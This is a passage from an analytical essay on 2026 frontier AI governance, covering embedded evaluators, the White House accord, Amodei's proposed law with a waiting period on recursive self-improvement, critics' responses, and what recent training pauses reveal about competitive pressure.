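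Embedded evaluators address the distrust between developers because they see training as it happens and can report on models the public has never used. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and by early December the company was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to thezvi. The vagueness matters because a company that chooses what evaluators may see and publish also limits what rivals can learn from them, as Anthropic did when it removed key evidence from METR's report.

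**The White House accord** of 29 September covers more companies but is less binding, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Under the collective action model, the accord could make developers more confident that others will take care, but it doesn't reduce what a company gains by breaking its word.

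In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls for a law requiring developers to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Outside bodies would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block those that posed unacceptable risks. The law would also require embedded evaluators and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. States could go beyond the federal minimum, and companies would remain liable for damage caused by negligence.

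His most unusual proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model that greatly advances the frontier to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. If each generation takes T days to build and developers must then wait w days before using it to build the next, the pace falls to T / (T + w) of its former level.

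| Time to build each generation | Pace with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The rule slows a fast loop more than a slow one. A 90-day wait allows at most about four model generations a year, however quickly AI can do research. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26. This calculation overstates the slowdown because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A developer could also try to avoid the rule by splitting one large advance into several small ones, so a regulator would need a good definition of a new frontier model.

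Trump vowed on the day of the accord never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and had said a few days earlier that the United States would not slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example shows that companies sometimes wait without an agreement, but voluntary restraint is hardest when the delay is long enough to lose the market.

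Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that Amodei's plan relies too heavily on a regulator whose motives nobody would control. He also suspected that costly rules would protect established companies from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom but rejects the idea that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader gains more than its followers from a limit that keeps companies in their current positions, although this doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

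Amodei also thinks that competition can improve safety. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This could reward caution, at least for practices that recruits notice. But he admits that the method works best for a leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company can encourage good practices from second place too, and that Anthropic's approach draws others into both the safety race and the superintelligence race.

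By early December 2026, developers had mostly taken steps that one company can take alone. Anthropic had evaluators in place, had delayed a training run and was trying out a waiting period. OpenAI was training its models offline and had proposed perplexity as a shared measure for setting limits. Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but the law he proposed was still an early outline.

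### What the record can show about cause

OpenAI paused for two weeks in August 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether competition shortened the pause, because nobody can observe how the company would have behaved without rivals. It might have paused for two months, in which case competition cut the pause by about three-quarters, or its engineers might have needed only two weeks for the work they had planned, in which case competition made no difference.

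The companies' explanations are useful evidence, but they are not neutral. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revised policy refer directly to rivals, which shows that both companies took competition into account when they wrote their rules. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* also quotes Amodei as writing that "the intensity of the race will make it increasingly hard" to focus on the risks of AI acting on its own. However, blaming competitors is convenient for a company that wants to relax a promise or wants a law to bind its competitors.

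The pauses rule out only the strongest version of the theory, in which competition prevents developers from taking any precaution that would set them back. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which developers wait when the delay is short compared with their lead. All the completed pauses lasted weeks, while leads in the industry last months. The pauses also coincided with incidents, press attention and political pressure, any of which could have made delay the better choice even for a company that cared only about profit.

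A better test would be a case where safety work takes longer than a developer can wait without falling behind. Anthropic may face one in January 2027, when it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. If it extends the delay while Google and OpenAI move ahead, that would be strong evidence that a developer can put caution before its competitive position. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it set beforehand and whether its evaluators agree that it was met. Otherwise they won't be able to tell whether Anthropic finished the safety work or started training without finishing it.
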